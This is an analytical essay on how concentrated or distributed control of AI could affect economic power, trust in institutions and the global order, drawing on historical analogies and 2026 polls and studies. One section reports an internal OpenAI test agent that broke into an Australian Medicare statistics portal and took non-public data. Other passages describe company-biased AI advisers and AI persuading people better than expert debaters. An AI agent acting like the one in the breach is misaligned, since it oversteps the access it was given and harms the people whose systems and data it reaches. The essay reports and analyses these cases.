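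Private companies sometimes set public rules long before AI. In November 1883, American railway companies divided the country into time zones on their own initiative, and most towns reset their clocks. Congress did not put the zones into law until 1918. The East India Company went much further, taxing and governing much of India with its own army until 1858. These cases complicate the economist Piergiuseppe Fortunato's argument, in Social Europe's *Big Tech and Populism Share a Common Enemy* (2026), that AI's concentration of economic power has no parallel in earlier eras, when the authority to set market rules stayed largely in public hands. He is more convincing when he points out that the same few AI suppliers are entering finance, health care, education and public administration at the same time.

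### Electricity

Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but electricity took decades to change how factories worked. According to Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories at the end of the century, and did not supply more than half until around 1920. At first, many owners replaced one large steam engine with one large motor and kept the old belts and shafts. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the work.

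Ownership became more concentrated as use spread. By 1932, eight holding companies controlled nearly three-quarters of the privately owned American electricity industry. A holding company owns shares in other companies, and a chain of them lets an investor control a great deal with little money. With half the shares at each of k levels, enough in practice for control, the investor has paid for only

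0.5ᵏ

of the company at the bottom. For four levels that is about 6 per cent. The industry also tried to influence what people believed about it. A Federal Trade Commission inquiry that began in 1928 found that electricity companies had paid academics and pressed publishers to change school textbooks.

One of the largest of these empires, Samuel Insull's, collapsed in 1932 and ruined many small investors. In 1935, Congress passed a law to break up the holding companies. By then about nine in ten city homes had electricity, but only about one in ten farms did, because a long line to a few farms earned too little to cover its cost. Half a century of falling costs had not connected most farms, but government loans to farmers' cooperatives did, and by the early 1950s around nine in ten had electricity.

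### Is it better to invent a technology or to spread it?

These histories don't settle whether a country becomes powerful by inventing a technology or by using it widely. Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* quotes the political scientist Daniel Drezner's version of a common view, that a great power becomes dominant through "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors". Jeffrey Ding argues instead in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that national power has depended more on how widely a country's economy adopted general-purpose technologies.

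Simple arithmetic shows why this could be true. If a new industry that makes up 5 per cent of a country's output doubles its productivity, national output rises by about 5 per cent. A technology that makes four-fifths of the economy 10 per cent more productive raises output by 8 per cent, although no single industry stands out.

Ding tests his argument on three industrial revolutions. In explaining how Britain overtook its rivals in the first, he emphasises the spread of iron machinery across many trades rather than the usual explanation, Britain's lead in cotton and steam. France had excellent scientists and elite engineering schools, but Britain had more mechanics who could install a machine in an ordinary workshop and keep it running.

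In the second, at the end of the nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals and its companies made most of the world's synthetic dyes. The United States nevertheless became the largest industrial power. Ding attributes this to machine tools and interchangeable parts, which American manufacturers used to make products such as sewing machines and bicycles, and to colleges that trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers.

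His third case is Japan, which did not overtake the United States, although many Americans expected it to. By the late 1980s, Japanese companies made about half of the world's semiconductors. But American companies outside the electronics industry used computers more widely than their Japanese counterparts, with the help of universities that had expanded computer science early.

The cases support Ding's view of long-run economic strength, but a lead in a single industry can matter a great deal in a conflict. Before the First World War, German chemists had learned to make ammonia from nitrogen in the air. When the British blockade cut off imported nitrates, this process helped Germany keep making explosives. Germany still lost, but it could hardly have fought for four years without synthetic ammonia.

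If AI follows Ding's pattern, a country whose hospitals, farms and small manufacturers use slightly older models well could gain more than the country with the best model. Open-weight models that trail the frontier by months would then be nearly good enough for this purpose. The leading-sector view would be more convincing if the best model could rapidly improve its successors or disable an enemy's defences.

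### How rivalry between states affects adoption

Drezner (2019), in *Technological change and international relations*, argues that technological change affects world politics and that world politics also affects the pace of technological change. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System* (2021), tested this idea on two centuries of data to learn why many countries adopt many technologies unusually fast in some periods.

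Their explanation starts from the fact that new technologies have enemies at home. Established businesses lobby against them, and governments often give in. A government has more reason to resist the lobbying if falling behind would leave it vulnerable to other states. In Milner and Solstad's model, a government chooses how much to support a new technology and may then face a dispute with another country. If one side is much stronger, the weaker one backs down. If they are closely matched, both may escalate, and additional strength is especially valuable. They define the competitiveness of the international system as

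τ = p/γ

where p is the chance of a dispute and γ measures how widely states differ in strength. If p is 20 per cent and γ is 1, competitiveness is 0.2. If γ doubles, competitiveness halves, and the government supports the new technology less.

To measure concentration, they used each state's share of the world's population, city dwellers, soldiers, military spending, steel production and energy use. The calculation is closely related to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index:

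concentration = √[(s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ² − 1/n) ÷ (1 − 1/n)]

The shares are fractions, and n is the number of states. The result is 0 when all states are equal and 1 when one state has everything. Four states with shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 score 0.26. The actual figure has varied between 0.22 and 0.42 since the early nineteenth century.

Milner and Solstad compared the concentration of power among states with the use of twenty technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in around 160 countries from 1820 to 2008. When concentration fell from its average of 0.28 to 0.24, the expected growth in use per person rose from 4.26 to 5.6 per cent a year, enough to double use in about 12 years instead of 16. The relationship was about 20 per cent stronger when they left out televisions and cash machines, which are of little help in a confrontation with another state.

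Sweden is their most detailed example. Its parliament had rejected public money for railways for more than 25 years, and some opponents warned that trains would spread cholera. Parliament changed its mind soon after the Crimean War broke out in October 1853. Johan August Gripenstedt, later the finance minister, compared railways to fortifications, and a naval engineering colonel took charge of building them. By the early 1870s, railways took up almost 15 per cent of government revenue.

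The example fits the theory less well than it seems to, because the concentration of power fell by only a third of a standard deviation between 1845 and 1853. By Milner and Solstad's estimate, a fall of that size would speed up adoption by less than half a percentage point a year. The outbreak of a major war probably influenced the Swedish parliament more than the gradual shift in the balance of power did.

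The statistics also have limits. Changes in concentration tended to come before changes in adoption, not the other way round, but something else could have driven both. In the worldwide data, the estimated effect of concentration shrinks by about a third when the analysis accounts for the spread of democracy. The measures of national power also partly measure technology, because they include steel and energy use, which depend on it. Leaving out those two components did not change the result much.

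If AI follows the same pattern, governments will adopt it fastest when several powers are closely matched. Fear of falling behind would help them overcome opposition from businesses that want to block useful competition, but it could also lead them to dismiss well-founded safety concerns.

A few dominant states can also restrict supply. Milner and Solstad cite research finding that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated during the Cold War to limit the spread of nuclear technology. They think their theory may apply less well to the most advanced technologies, such as machines for making computer chips. Since AI depends on those machines, their average for tractors and telephones is a weak guide to how fast AI will spread.

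### Nuclear weapons and Orwell's rule

Nuclear weapons, which people often compare with advanced AI, are not a general-purpose technology. They do not make businesses or schools more productive, so governments could restrict them without giving up much else. Enriched uranium and plutonium are also hard to produce, while anyone can copy an open-weight model. The comparison is useful mainly for thinking about what happens when only a few states can afford a decisive weapon.

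The Nation's *Atom Bomb* (1945) put the cost of the first bombs at $2 billion, the same as nine days of the war. Two months later, George Orwell argued in *You and the Atom Bomb* that an age tends towards despotism when its dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, and that the common people have a chance when it is cheap and simple. He thought tanks, battleships and bombers favoured tyrants, while muskets and rifles had helped the American and French revolutions succeed. Because the atomic bomb was so expensive, he expected a few huge states to divide the world among themselves and their subjects to lose all power to revolt.

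Orwell was partly right. Two superpowers did dominate world politics for four decades, and only nine states have nuclear weapons today, although President Kennedy feared in 1963 that there might be 15 to 25 by the 1970s. But revolt did not end. The United States lost in Vietnam and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, both to opponents without nuclear weapons, and dozens of colonies became independent. As the Los Angeles Times' *Orwell’s 5 greatest essays* (2013) points out, Orwell did not foresee what would happen when one of the giant states collapsed. The Soviet Union still had tens of thousands of warheads when it broke up in 1991, but they could not stop Lithuanians from voting for independence or miners from striking.

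Expensive weapons did not make their owners despotic either. The United States, Britain, France and India have all kept holding elections since acquiring nuclear weapons. South Africa's white-minority government built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before the country's first election open to all races, in 1994. Cheap weapons have an equally mixed record. Afghans with rifles and portable missiles helped to drive out the Soviet army, but civil war and then Taliban rule followed.

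Orwell's rule would work better if it included how rulers can use a weapon. A nuclear bomb is useless for policing a city, but tanks cleared the streets around Tiananmen Square in 1989 because their crews obeyed. Facial-recognition software is much cheaper than a bomb, and Chinese police already use it to contain unrest. Comparing AI to nuclear weapons is therefore probably too reassuring about how AI could affect power inside a country.

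The rule is also hard to apply to AI because training a frontier model is very expensive, while copying an open-weight one costs almost nothing. Battleships were expensive regardless of what their builders published, but whether AI is more like a battleship or a musket depends partly on whether developers choose to publish their models' weights.

### Where the analogies fail

Earlier machines replaced particular kinds of labour, such as hand milling by water mills and copying by printing presses. People still had to run and repair the machines, and displaced workers could look for jobs that no machine could do. 80,000 Hours argues that AI is different because it could automate many kinds of work at once. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak to build the first atomic bombs, but with AI, a future project on that scale might need only a few people.

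Earlier machines also contributed little to their own improvement. Steam engines did pump water out of the mines that supplied their coal, and engineers have long used computers to design better chips. But human inventors still did most of the thinking, so improvements could not come much faster than people thought of them. AI that could do the research itself might remove this limit, at least until a shortage of chips or the wait for experiments slowed progress.

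AI may also differ from earlier technologies in who keeps the profits. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* argues that the benefits of earlier booms spread widely, partly because infrastructure owners could capture only some of them. When a railway went bankrupt, someone else could buy its tracks cheaply and run them for decades. Large cloud companies may be able to charge enough to keep much more of the gains from AI, whether the boom continues or ends in a crash that leaves only a few of them. Open-weight models could be an exception, but AI chips would be much less useful to a later buyer than railway tracks because they become outdated within years.

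But people have often claimed that a new technology was unlike any other. Orwell mocked the idea that the aeroplane had abolished frontiers. In 1964, a group that included the Nobel laureate Linus Pauling told President Johnson that computers and automation were breaking the link between jobs and income. American unemployment fell from about 5 per cent that year to below 4 per cent by 1969.

Earlier failed predictions are a good reason to distrust confident dates, but they do not prove that the next prediction is wrong. Demand for working horses in America grew during the railway age, because goods had to be hauled to and from the stations. The country had about 25 million horses and mules around 1915. Trucks and tractors could do most of their remaining work, and by 1960 only about 3 million were left. Anyone extrapolating from the previous century of rising demand would have missed this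 decline. Unlike horses, people can vote, own property and learn new trades, so the example shows only that a long run of successful adjustment can end.

Historical comparisons can also easily mislead, because we remember the technologies that mattered. Suppose that a few owners control 100 inventions at first, then 20 spread widely and change the world while 80 stay expensive or disappear. A historian who studies only the famous 20 will find that control always broke down, although it did so in only a fifth of cases. Milner and Solstad's study raises the same problem. They chose their twenty technologies partly because many countries used them, so their results concern how fast successful technologies spread, not how likely a new one is to succeed.

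Ding partly guards against this by including Japan, which led in an important industry without overtaking its rival. The history of printing needs a similar comparison, and China provides one. Chinese printers were producing books from carved wooden blocks centuries before Gutenberg, and one of them made movable type in the 1040s. Printed books helped candidates prepare for the imperial civil service examinations, and the emperors faced nothing like the Reformation.

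## How could concentration or distribution change trust in institutions?

The effect of AI concentration on trust in institutions is hard to measure directly. Control of AI has shifted in most countries at once, alongside changes in prices, governments and wars, so a fall in trust could have many causes. The case for an effect therefore has to be made in steps: control of AI changes something people judge an institution by, such as how well it works or whose interests it serves, and that change raises or lowers their trust. Research on earlier technology supports some of these steps well, but others are only arguments so far.

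At least five mechanisms could connect control of AI with trust, and each could raise or lower it.

| Mechanism | If AI is concentrated | If AI is distributed |
|---|---|---|
| Performance of public services | Every agency can get a very good system quickly, but one fault can affect them all | Agencies can choose and replace systems, but quality varies and fraudsters have better tools too |
| Perceived capture by private interests | A government that needs a few suppliers may seem afraid to regulate them | No supplier has much leverage, but it is harder to work out who is responsible |
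| Citizens' say | Executives whom nobody elected make rules for everyone | People can organise and challenge decisions, but automated messages may drown them out |
| Control of information | A few owners can hide or slant information, which may keep trust high | People can expose misconduct more easily, and spread falsehoods more easily |
| Suppliers the public cannot inspect | Officials may have to take a company's word for what its system did | Outsiders can test open-weight models, but may still be unable to explain their decisions |

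These effects can offset one another. A single very good AI supplier might raise trust in the tax office by shortening its queues, but also gain so much influence over ministers that trust in the government falls. Trust in AI companies can also change independently of trust in the government that regulates them.

### Trust in AI companies in 2026

Reuters and Ipsos polled 1,277 American adults online over four days ending on 20 September 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 73 per cent worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society. The same share thought it more important for the United States to develop AI safely and responsibly than to stay ahead of the rest of the world, while 23 per cent put staying ahead first. The share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36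 per cent in August to 39 per cent, but if the August sample was about as large, that rise could easily be due to chance.

Most respondents wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards, but they did not necessarily trust those officials. Someone who distrusts both the government and AI companies may still prefer a regulator whom voters can replace to a company that regulates itself. The poll also can't show whether concentration itself bothered people, since a respondent might worry as much about a hundred careless developers as about five.

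Information Age's *Australians may love genAI, but we don’t trust it* reports that only 4 per cent of respondents to a survey by Australia's privacy regulator, released in May 2026, thought AI companies worthy of their trust. The survey was about privacy, which probably made people think of the companies' weakest point. In a separate survey of 17,310 Australians by the research firm Roy Morgan, OpenAI entered the bottom 20 for the first time, as the country's nineteenth most distrusted company.

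Yet 10.5 million Australians use ChatGPT, so people evidently rely on a product without trusting its maker. Roy Morgan's chief executive, Michele Levine, said that distrust does not make everyone leave at once, but makes a brand more vulnerable as alternatives become available. This suggests that competition among suppliers of comparable AI gives a distrusted company a reason to behave better, because its customers can leave. A company that is the only supplier of AI people need can keep its customers even if they distrust it.

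### Public services and the people they serve

The OECD counts reliability among the drivers of trust, so a government that used AI to answer benefit claims in minutes would probably gain some trust. Concentration would change how failures are distributed. Suppose that ten agencies each face a 5 per cent chance of a serious AI failure in any year. If they use unrelated systems, the chance that at least one of them fails is

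1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40 per cent

Suppose ten public offices across a country each have a 5 per cent chance of an AI failure in a given year. If they use separate systems that fail independently, the public would see frequent local failures. If they all use the same system and any fault affects all of them, there is a 5 per cent chance that all ten fail together and a 95 per cent chance that none does, so the public would see a rare national failure. The average is half a failure a year in both cases, and it isn't obvious which would damage trust more. People can compare a failing office with one that works and blame the office, but they can't do this when every office fails. However, frequent local failures could also convince them that nothing works.

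Governments can also lose trust through software that no powerful supplier imposed on them. From the mid-2010s, Australia's welfare agency ran an automated scheme, known as Robodebt, that estimated people's fortnightly earnings by averaging their annual income, then demanded that they repay benefits. The method was unlawful, and in 2020 the government agreed to refund about 470,000 debts. The calculation was simple enough to do in a spreadsheet, and the fault lay in the policy, so having many AI suppliers to choose from would not have helped the people told to repay.

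People can believe that a service serves somebody else's interests even when it works well. A ministry that buys AI from the only competent supplier may look captured by that supplier even if it negotiated honestly. With several suppliers, auditors can compare prices and a losing bidder can complain in public, which makes it easier for the ministry to prove that it acted honestly.

Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes an extreme scenario of capture in which governments desperate for growth and afraid of foreign rivals exempt AI companies from ordinary rules. The exemptions give these companies an advantage in buying other businesses, and they absorb much of the energy and transport industries. They then become partners of the state because of security concerns. They could cut off a disfavoured firm or a whole country from applications it could not do without,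 and Carvalho compares such a cutoff to a national strike.

Carvalho also extends the dependence argument to the ties between social classes. He expects the rich to dismantle institutions such as public schools and withdraw from ordinary society once AI and robots can do everyone else's work. He also fears that people would lose their skills, partly because they would have fewer successful people to learn from, and so become even easier to replace. The closest precedent he can find is colonialism, which destroyed the cultures of many indigenous societies.

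Carvalho calls this scenario a tail risk, an unlikely but extremely bad outcome, and accepts that AI might bring abundance and freedom instead. The scenario also requires voters to let the rich dismantle institutions that most people use.

Carvalho thinks the rise of the AI companies depends on how well they are protected from competitors, but that the breakdown of institutions and the loss of human skills do not. Spreading AI among more companies would therefore do little for the ties between classes unless ownership or income also spread.

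Having a say affects citizens' trust in an institution even when it rules against them. People tend to accept an unfavourable ruling more readily if they think the procedure was fair and somebody listened to them. An AI system could give every claimant unlimited time to explain their case, but claimants may not feel heard if nobody with authority reads what they wrote.

A survey experiment could separate people's objections to automation from their objections to its owners. Researchers would give randomly chosen people the same account of a refused benefit claim and vary only whether an official or an AI system made the decision, who owned the system, and whether the claimant could appeal to a person. If trust fell only when a foreign company owned the system, ownership would be the problem. If trust fell equally for every owner but recovered when claimants could appeal, governments could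 protect it by offering appeals, without changing who controls AI.

### What happened when mobile internet spread

The best evidence on information and trust comes from third-generation (3G) mobile networks, the first that let people browse the web freely and watch videos on their phones. *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2021) combined maps of the networks' expansion with Gallup surveys of 840,537 people in 2,232 regions of 116 countries from 2008 to 2017. Gallup asked people whether they had confidence in the national government, the courts and the honesty of elections, and whether government corruption was widespread.

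The networks reached different regions at different times, so Guriev and colleagues could compare changes in confidence between regions. In simplified form, they estimated

confidence = γ × 3G coverage + region effect + year effect + other factors

where coverage is the share of a region's people who live within reach of a 3G signal. The region effect accounts for everything permanent about a place, such as a long history of bad government. The year effect accounts for worldwide events such as a financial crisis. The other factors include income, unemployment, education and democracy. What remains is whether confidence fell in a region as its own coverage grew.

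It did. For confidence in the national government, γ was −0.063. Coverage grew by 39 percentage points in an average region over the decade, which gives

−0.063 × 39 ≈ −2.5 percentage points

from an average level of 51 per cent. Among rural residents the fall was 3.5 points. The share of people who thought corruption was widespread rose by 1.4 points, from an average of 77 per cent. On a combined measure of approval, the effect was about as large as that of a 2.2-point rise in unemployment.

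Guriev and colleagues found no sign that phone companies had expanded 3G in places where the government was already losing support. Future coverage did not predict current approval. In regions where coverage jumped by more than half the population in a single year, approval fell just after the jump, not before it. Earlier 2G networks, which carried calls and texts but hardly any internet traffic, did not reduce approval. 3G also did not reduce confidence in the local police, whose work people can see for themselves.

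They also used lightning, which damages network equipment and so delays 3G coverage, especially in poorer countries. Regions with frequent lightning got 3G more slowly for a reason that has little to do with politics, and this comparison also showed that 3G reduced approval. Taken together, the evidence suggests that mobile internet probably caused the fall.

The effect varied widely between countries. Where governments censored the internet, 3G had no effect on approval, although it still got more people online. Where the internet was free but the government controlled newspapers and television, approval fell more than elsewhere, presumably because phones gave people their first independent news. In the eight least corrupt countries, which included Denmark, Japan and the United Kingdom, approval rose, perhaps because people there saw that other countries' governments were worse.

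Real corruption was an important part of the explanation. Guriev and colleagues used an index of corruption incidents based on outside analysts' reports, not on public opinion. In regions with full 3G coverage, a typical increase in the index lowered the share of people who thought their government was clean by 2.9 percentage points. In regions with no coverage, the change was only 0.4 points and could have been due to chance. The Panama Papers, a 2016 leak of documents about offshore companies, gave a similar result. In countries with more of these companies, perceived corruption differed more between regions with 3G and regions without it.

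A small calculation shows why an open flow of information can raise or lower trust. Suppose that people think there is a 70 per cent chance that their government is honest. A corrupt government has a 60 per cent chance of suffering a public scandal during the year. An honest one has a 10 per cent chance, because some accusations are false. If a scandal breaks, the probability that the government is honest falls to

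(0.7 × 0.1) ÷ (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 28 per cent

If no scandal breaks, it rises to

(0.7 × 0.9) ÷ (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4) = 84 per cent

Now suppose the government can block every such story. People can no longer learn anything from the absence of stories, so their estimate stays at 70 per cent whether or not the government is honest. Controlling information therefore helps a corrupt government, but it prevents an honest one from showing that it deserves more trust.

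Trust can therefore stay high because people cannot find out what their government does. The study's results under censorship fit this explanation, although people in such countries may also hide their loss of confidence from interviewers. Either way, if AI became concentrated in a country and surveys showed no fall in trust, that would not be very reassuring unless journalists and the opposition could still publish what they found.

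In European elections, access to an open internet helped populists but not other opposition parties. The average expansion of 3G reduced the governing party's vote share by 4.7 percentage points, while right-wing populists gained 4.6 points and left-wing populists gained 3.6. If voters had only learned about corruption, the other opposition parties should have gained too. Guriev and colleagues had no data to test how much false stories contributed, but they describe how supporters of Jair Bolsonaro spread such stories through WhatsApp during Brazil's 2018 election.

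Wide access to AI could extend what 3G began, for example by letting a local newspaper search a million leaked documents in an afternoon. But 3G gave people access to many competing sources, while a chatbot usually gives one answer. If most people got their news from two or three companies' models, those companies could decide what was worth mentioning, even in a country with no censorship.

### Biased advice and persuasion

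80,000 Hours uses the term "epistemic interference" for anything that weakens people's ability to understand what is happening and act together in their own interests. AI companies and governments may keep their most advanced work secret, and events may move too fast for anyone without the best AI to follow. People may come to depend on AI advice that slightly favors the company that built it. The most powerful actors could also use AI to lobby each legislator individually, offering campaign money and help.

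A company could train its model in a way that favours the company's interests without anyone intending it. An 80,000 Hours article describes a fictional scenario in which a president proposes to block a merger between two AI companies. Citizens ask their AI advisers about it, and nearly all of those advisers run on models from the merging companies. The models produce persuasive arguments that the merger is good for the country, and the proposal fails. 80,000 Hours calls this the least studied of the dangers it describes, and is unsure how well people's existing scepticism would protect them.

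If there were many independent models, suspicious users could compare their answers, and companies would have a reason to publicise any bias they found in a rival's model. But people could also choose whichever model agreed with them. Supporters of the government might then hear that the courts were fair while its opponents heard that the courts were corrupt, and neither group's trust would depend much on what the courts did.

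Researchers now have good evidence on how persuasive AI can be. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In most of the experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with an AI system or a person trying to persuade them, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether they were talking to an AI or a person.

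The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, were paid to prepare for about eight hours, and could win up to £1,000. They moved people's ratings by 8.3 points compared with a neutral conversation, and AI moved ratings by 4.6 points more than they did. Among people who initially opposed the proposal they discussed, 48 per cent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to humans, depending on the group. Coaching the debaters with the same AI narrowed the gap but did not close it.

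AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to human message length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was better than the number of accurate claims did. People could also barely tell when the other side was giving them false information.

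AI also changed how much people donated to charity. In the last experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to AI or to a professional fundraiser. Compared with a neutral conversation, AI raised donations by 21.3 pence, more than three times the 6.6 pence increase from fundraisers.

Most of the effect on opinions disappeared with time. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again five to ten months later, and AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after four and a half months. These were also paid volunteers who agreed to a long conversation. In ordinary life, the average change in opinion depends on reach:

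average change = share of people reached × change per person

A campaign that persuaded 2 per cent of the population to have such a conversation would move average opinion by about a quarter of a point at first, and by much less after several months. A company whose assistant talked to half the population could move it far more, particularly if weekly conversations made the effect last longer. Nobody knows whether they would, because each participant's later opinion reflected only a few conversations.

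The experiments tested opinions about policies, not trust in institutions, so we can only infer that AI could raise confidence in a ministry in the same way. Trust may be harder to change when people have their own experience of an institution, as the 3G study's result for local police suggests, and easier when hardly anyone deals with the institution directly, as with a central bank.

Hackenburg and colleagues point out that equal access would not remove developers' power. If supporters and opponents of a new AI law both rented the best available model, its developer could still make it argue for one side and refuse to argue for the other. Distribution would help only if people could also get comparable models from developers with different interests. Cheap persuasion could then let a small charity compete with a wealthy lobby, although it would also help fraudsters.

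### Learning about a failure from the company responsible

When a public body uses a model that outsiders cannot examine, citizens may have no way to check the body's decisions. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, note that government agencies increasingly use AI to write, interpret and carry out policy, while the law on giving reasons and reviewing decisions still assumes that a human official made them. An official who relied on a supplier's model to refuse a permit may be unable to tell a court why it was refused.

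Opaque software has caused serious harm even without AI. Accounting software that Fujitsu supplied to Britain's Post Office reported shortfalls that did not exist. Between 1999 and 2015, more than 900 people who ran local branches received criminal convictions in cases that relied on its data. They could not inspect the software, and courts presumed that it worked.

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues propose treating some advanced AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, the state and companies. They are describing the systems' influence and do not claim that AI is a person. But a company could use the same language to blame its product. An incident in Australia in 2026 shows why it matters whom the law holds responsible.

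Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending as part of a test. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps by itself, and this one lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public models. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), it first tried and failed to get non-public data from a health research agency. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

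OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. It told the Australian government on 10 September by emailing a public address for reporting security problems. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, did not notice the email until the next afternoon or confirm the weakness until 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

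By that account, the prime minister's office learned of the breach 92 days after it happened. OpenAI recorded what its agent had done 54 days after the breach and first told someone in Australia 29 days later. The information then took another nine days to pass through the Australian government to the prime minister's office. OpenAI said it had spent its part of the delay "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the way the company had notified his government unacceptable.

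OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October and said the company had "work to do to rebuild trust with the Australian people", The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined to appear.

Australia depended on OpenAI for information in this case, though not as a customer, because the government learned of the intrusion from the company. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026) reports that Albanese had also been trying to attract AI investment, and quotes Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, as saying that Australia had "no federal oversight of AI models". Citizens have reason to suspect that a government in that position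 will be lenient with a company, since it has incentives to be.

In November the government announced an AI safety authority with the power to fine companies, independent evaluations of models, and a duty to report incidents as quickly as possible, according to Qubit's *Ausztrália AI-hatóságot állít fel* (2026). OpenAI had probably committed no crime under existing law, and the police had not opened a case because nobody had filed a formal complaint. The government will therefore consider a new offence for companies that develop a harmful model without taking every reasonable step to prevent the harm. This would hold the company responsible regardless of whether the agent is seen as an actor.

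The AI researcher Toby Walsh said fines would not deter such rich companies and that their executives should face criminal liability. David Shoebridge of the Greens accused the government of giving in to the technology industry. The government had also accepted all 18 recommendations of its rapid review but had not yet published the review, so citizens could not judge whether the response matched the findings. Parliament obtained more disclosure in late November, when a senator's request led a minister to release almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, the source of much of the public timeline.

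It is unclear whether the incident changed Australians' trust. Kwon's remark about rebuilding trust was an apology and does not show that trust fell. A JWS Research survey found that 44 per cent of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17 per cent as an opportunity, but it was from August, before the public knew of the breach. The privacy regulator's survey and Roy Morgan's ranking were even earlier. To detect a change, a pollster would have to repeat one of those questions and compare the answers, preferably also with answers from a similar country where no breach made the news.

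The case also shows an advantage of concentration. OpenAI had records of what its agents had done, and parliament knew whom to summon. If an unknown person had used an open-weight model to break into the same portal, perhaps nobody would have reviewed its logs or sent an email. An identifiable supplier can be held to account, provided the law requires it to tell people promptly and penalizes it if it does not.

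### Does distrust come first?

Trust may also affect who controls AI. Most Australians already distrusted AI companies before they heard about the Medicare portal breach, and this distrust may have made it easier for the government to propose strict rules. The opposition also supported the rules. The breach and the existing distrust probably both contributed, but their effects are hard to separate.

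Rules adopted because people distrust large AI companies could make AI more concentrated. Suppose evaluations and incident reporting cost every developer $20 million a year. This is 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, but 40 per cent for one that earns $50 million. If the smaller company leaves the market as a result, the large companies will face less competition. Legislators could avoid this by applying the requirements only to the most capable models or by having a public body pay for the tests.

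Distrust of the government could have the opposite effect. People who expect officials to abuse a licensing system may want developers to publish their models so that no authority can withdraw them. Distrust of foreign suppliers could lead a country to pay for a national model, which would spread AI among countries while concentrating it at home.

However, public opinion does not always determine policy. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55 per cent of Americans thought it would be good to slow down AI development and 13 per cent thought it would be bad, but President Trump favoured developing it fast. AI companies still made decisions about the pace of development, even though public trust in them was low.

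A simple comparison of countries could mislead about whether concentrated AI reduces trust in institutions. If countries with concentrated AI turned out to have low trust, concentration might have reduced trust, or distrustful voters might have demanded rules that only large companies could afford to follow. Corruption could also have caused both, by discrediting the government and steering its contracts to a favoured company.

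Researchers could run a better test by adapting Guriev and colleagues' method. Public agencies buy software on fixed-term contracts, and the end dates usually have nothing to do with current opinion. Researchers could measure trust in each agency for several years before and after it moved from systems it chose itself to a single dominant supplier. If trust was steady beforehand and fell only after the change, concentration would be the likelier cause. If trust had already been falling, the agency might have changed supplier because it was in trouble. The test would still miss some effects, since a scandal about one supplier could reduce trust in agencies that had never used it.

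## How could the spread of AI among countries change the global order?

AI could leave the world with one dominant country, two rivals or many capable countries. In 2026, the pattern differs by layer of AI. American companies own most of the compute, the United States and China train nearly all the frontier models, and people almost everywhere use those models.

### One dominant country

In *The World in Depression* (1973), the economist Charles Kindleberger argued that the slump of the 1930s was so severe because no country was both able and willing to stabilise the world economy. Britain no longer had the means, and the United States had them but chose not to act. Political scientists developed this idea into hegemonic stability theory, the view that international order is most secure when one dominant country, or hegemon, maintains it.

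Suppose a worldwide system for detecting AI-assisted cyberattacks would cost $10 billion and bring $30 billion in benefits, shared among countries according to their output. A country with 40 per cent of world output would gain $12 billion, so it would pay for the whole system by itself if it had to. If ten countries had 10 per cent each, each would gain only $3 billion and would rather let the others pay.

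Robert Keohane replied in *After Hegemony* (1984) that countries can cooperate without a hegemon if they have institutions that show who is keeping the rules. In the example, the ten countries could pay $1 billion each and gain $3 billion. Duncan Snidal objected in 1985 that a hegemon can also force weaker countries to pay while it takes most of the benefit. The theory also has a mixed record. Stephen Krasner found in 1976 that the distribution of power explained the openness of world trade in only three of the six periods he examined since 1820.

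A country that dominated AI could enforce safety rules on everyone else, but nobody could make it follow them. It might also be unwilling to enforce them. According to Chatham House, a foreign policy institute in London, the United States has no incentive to restrain its AI companies through international agreements when it can regulate them at home if it chooses. This resembles the economic historian Charles Kindleberger's account of the 1930s, in which the United States was unwilling to stabilize the world economy.

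*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two degrees of military advantage from AI. A country with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its opponents, for example by wrecking their infrastructure with a cyberweapon, but they would still have their nuclear weapons. A country with a "strategic monopoly" could neutralise those weapons too, perhaps because its AI could locate every submarine and mobile missile launcher. Its rivals would have no hope of winning a war against it and very little to bargain with.

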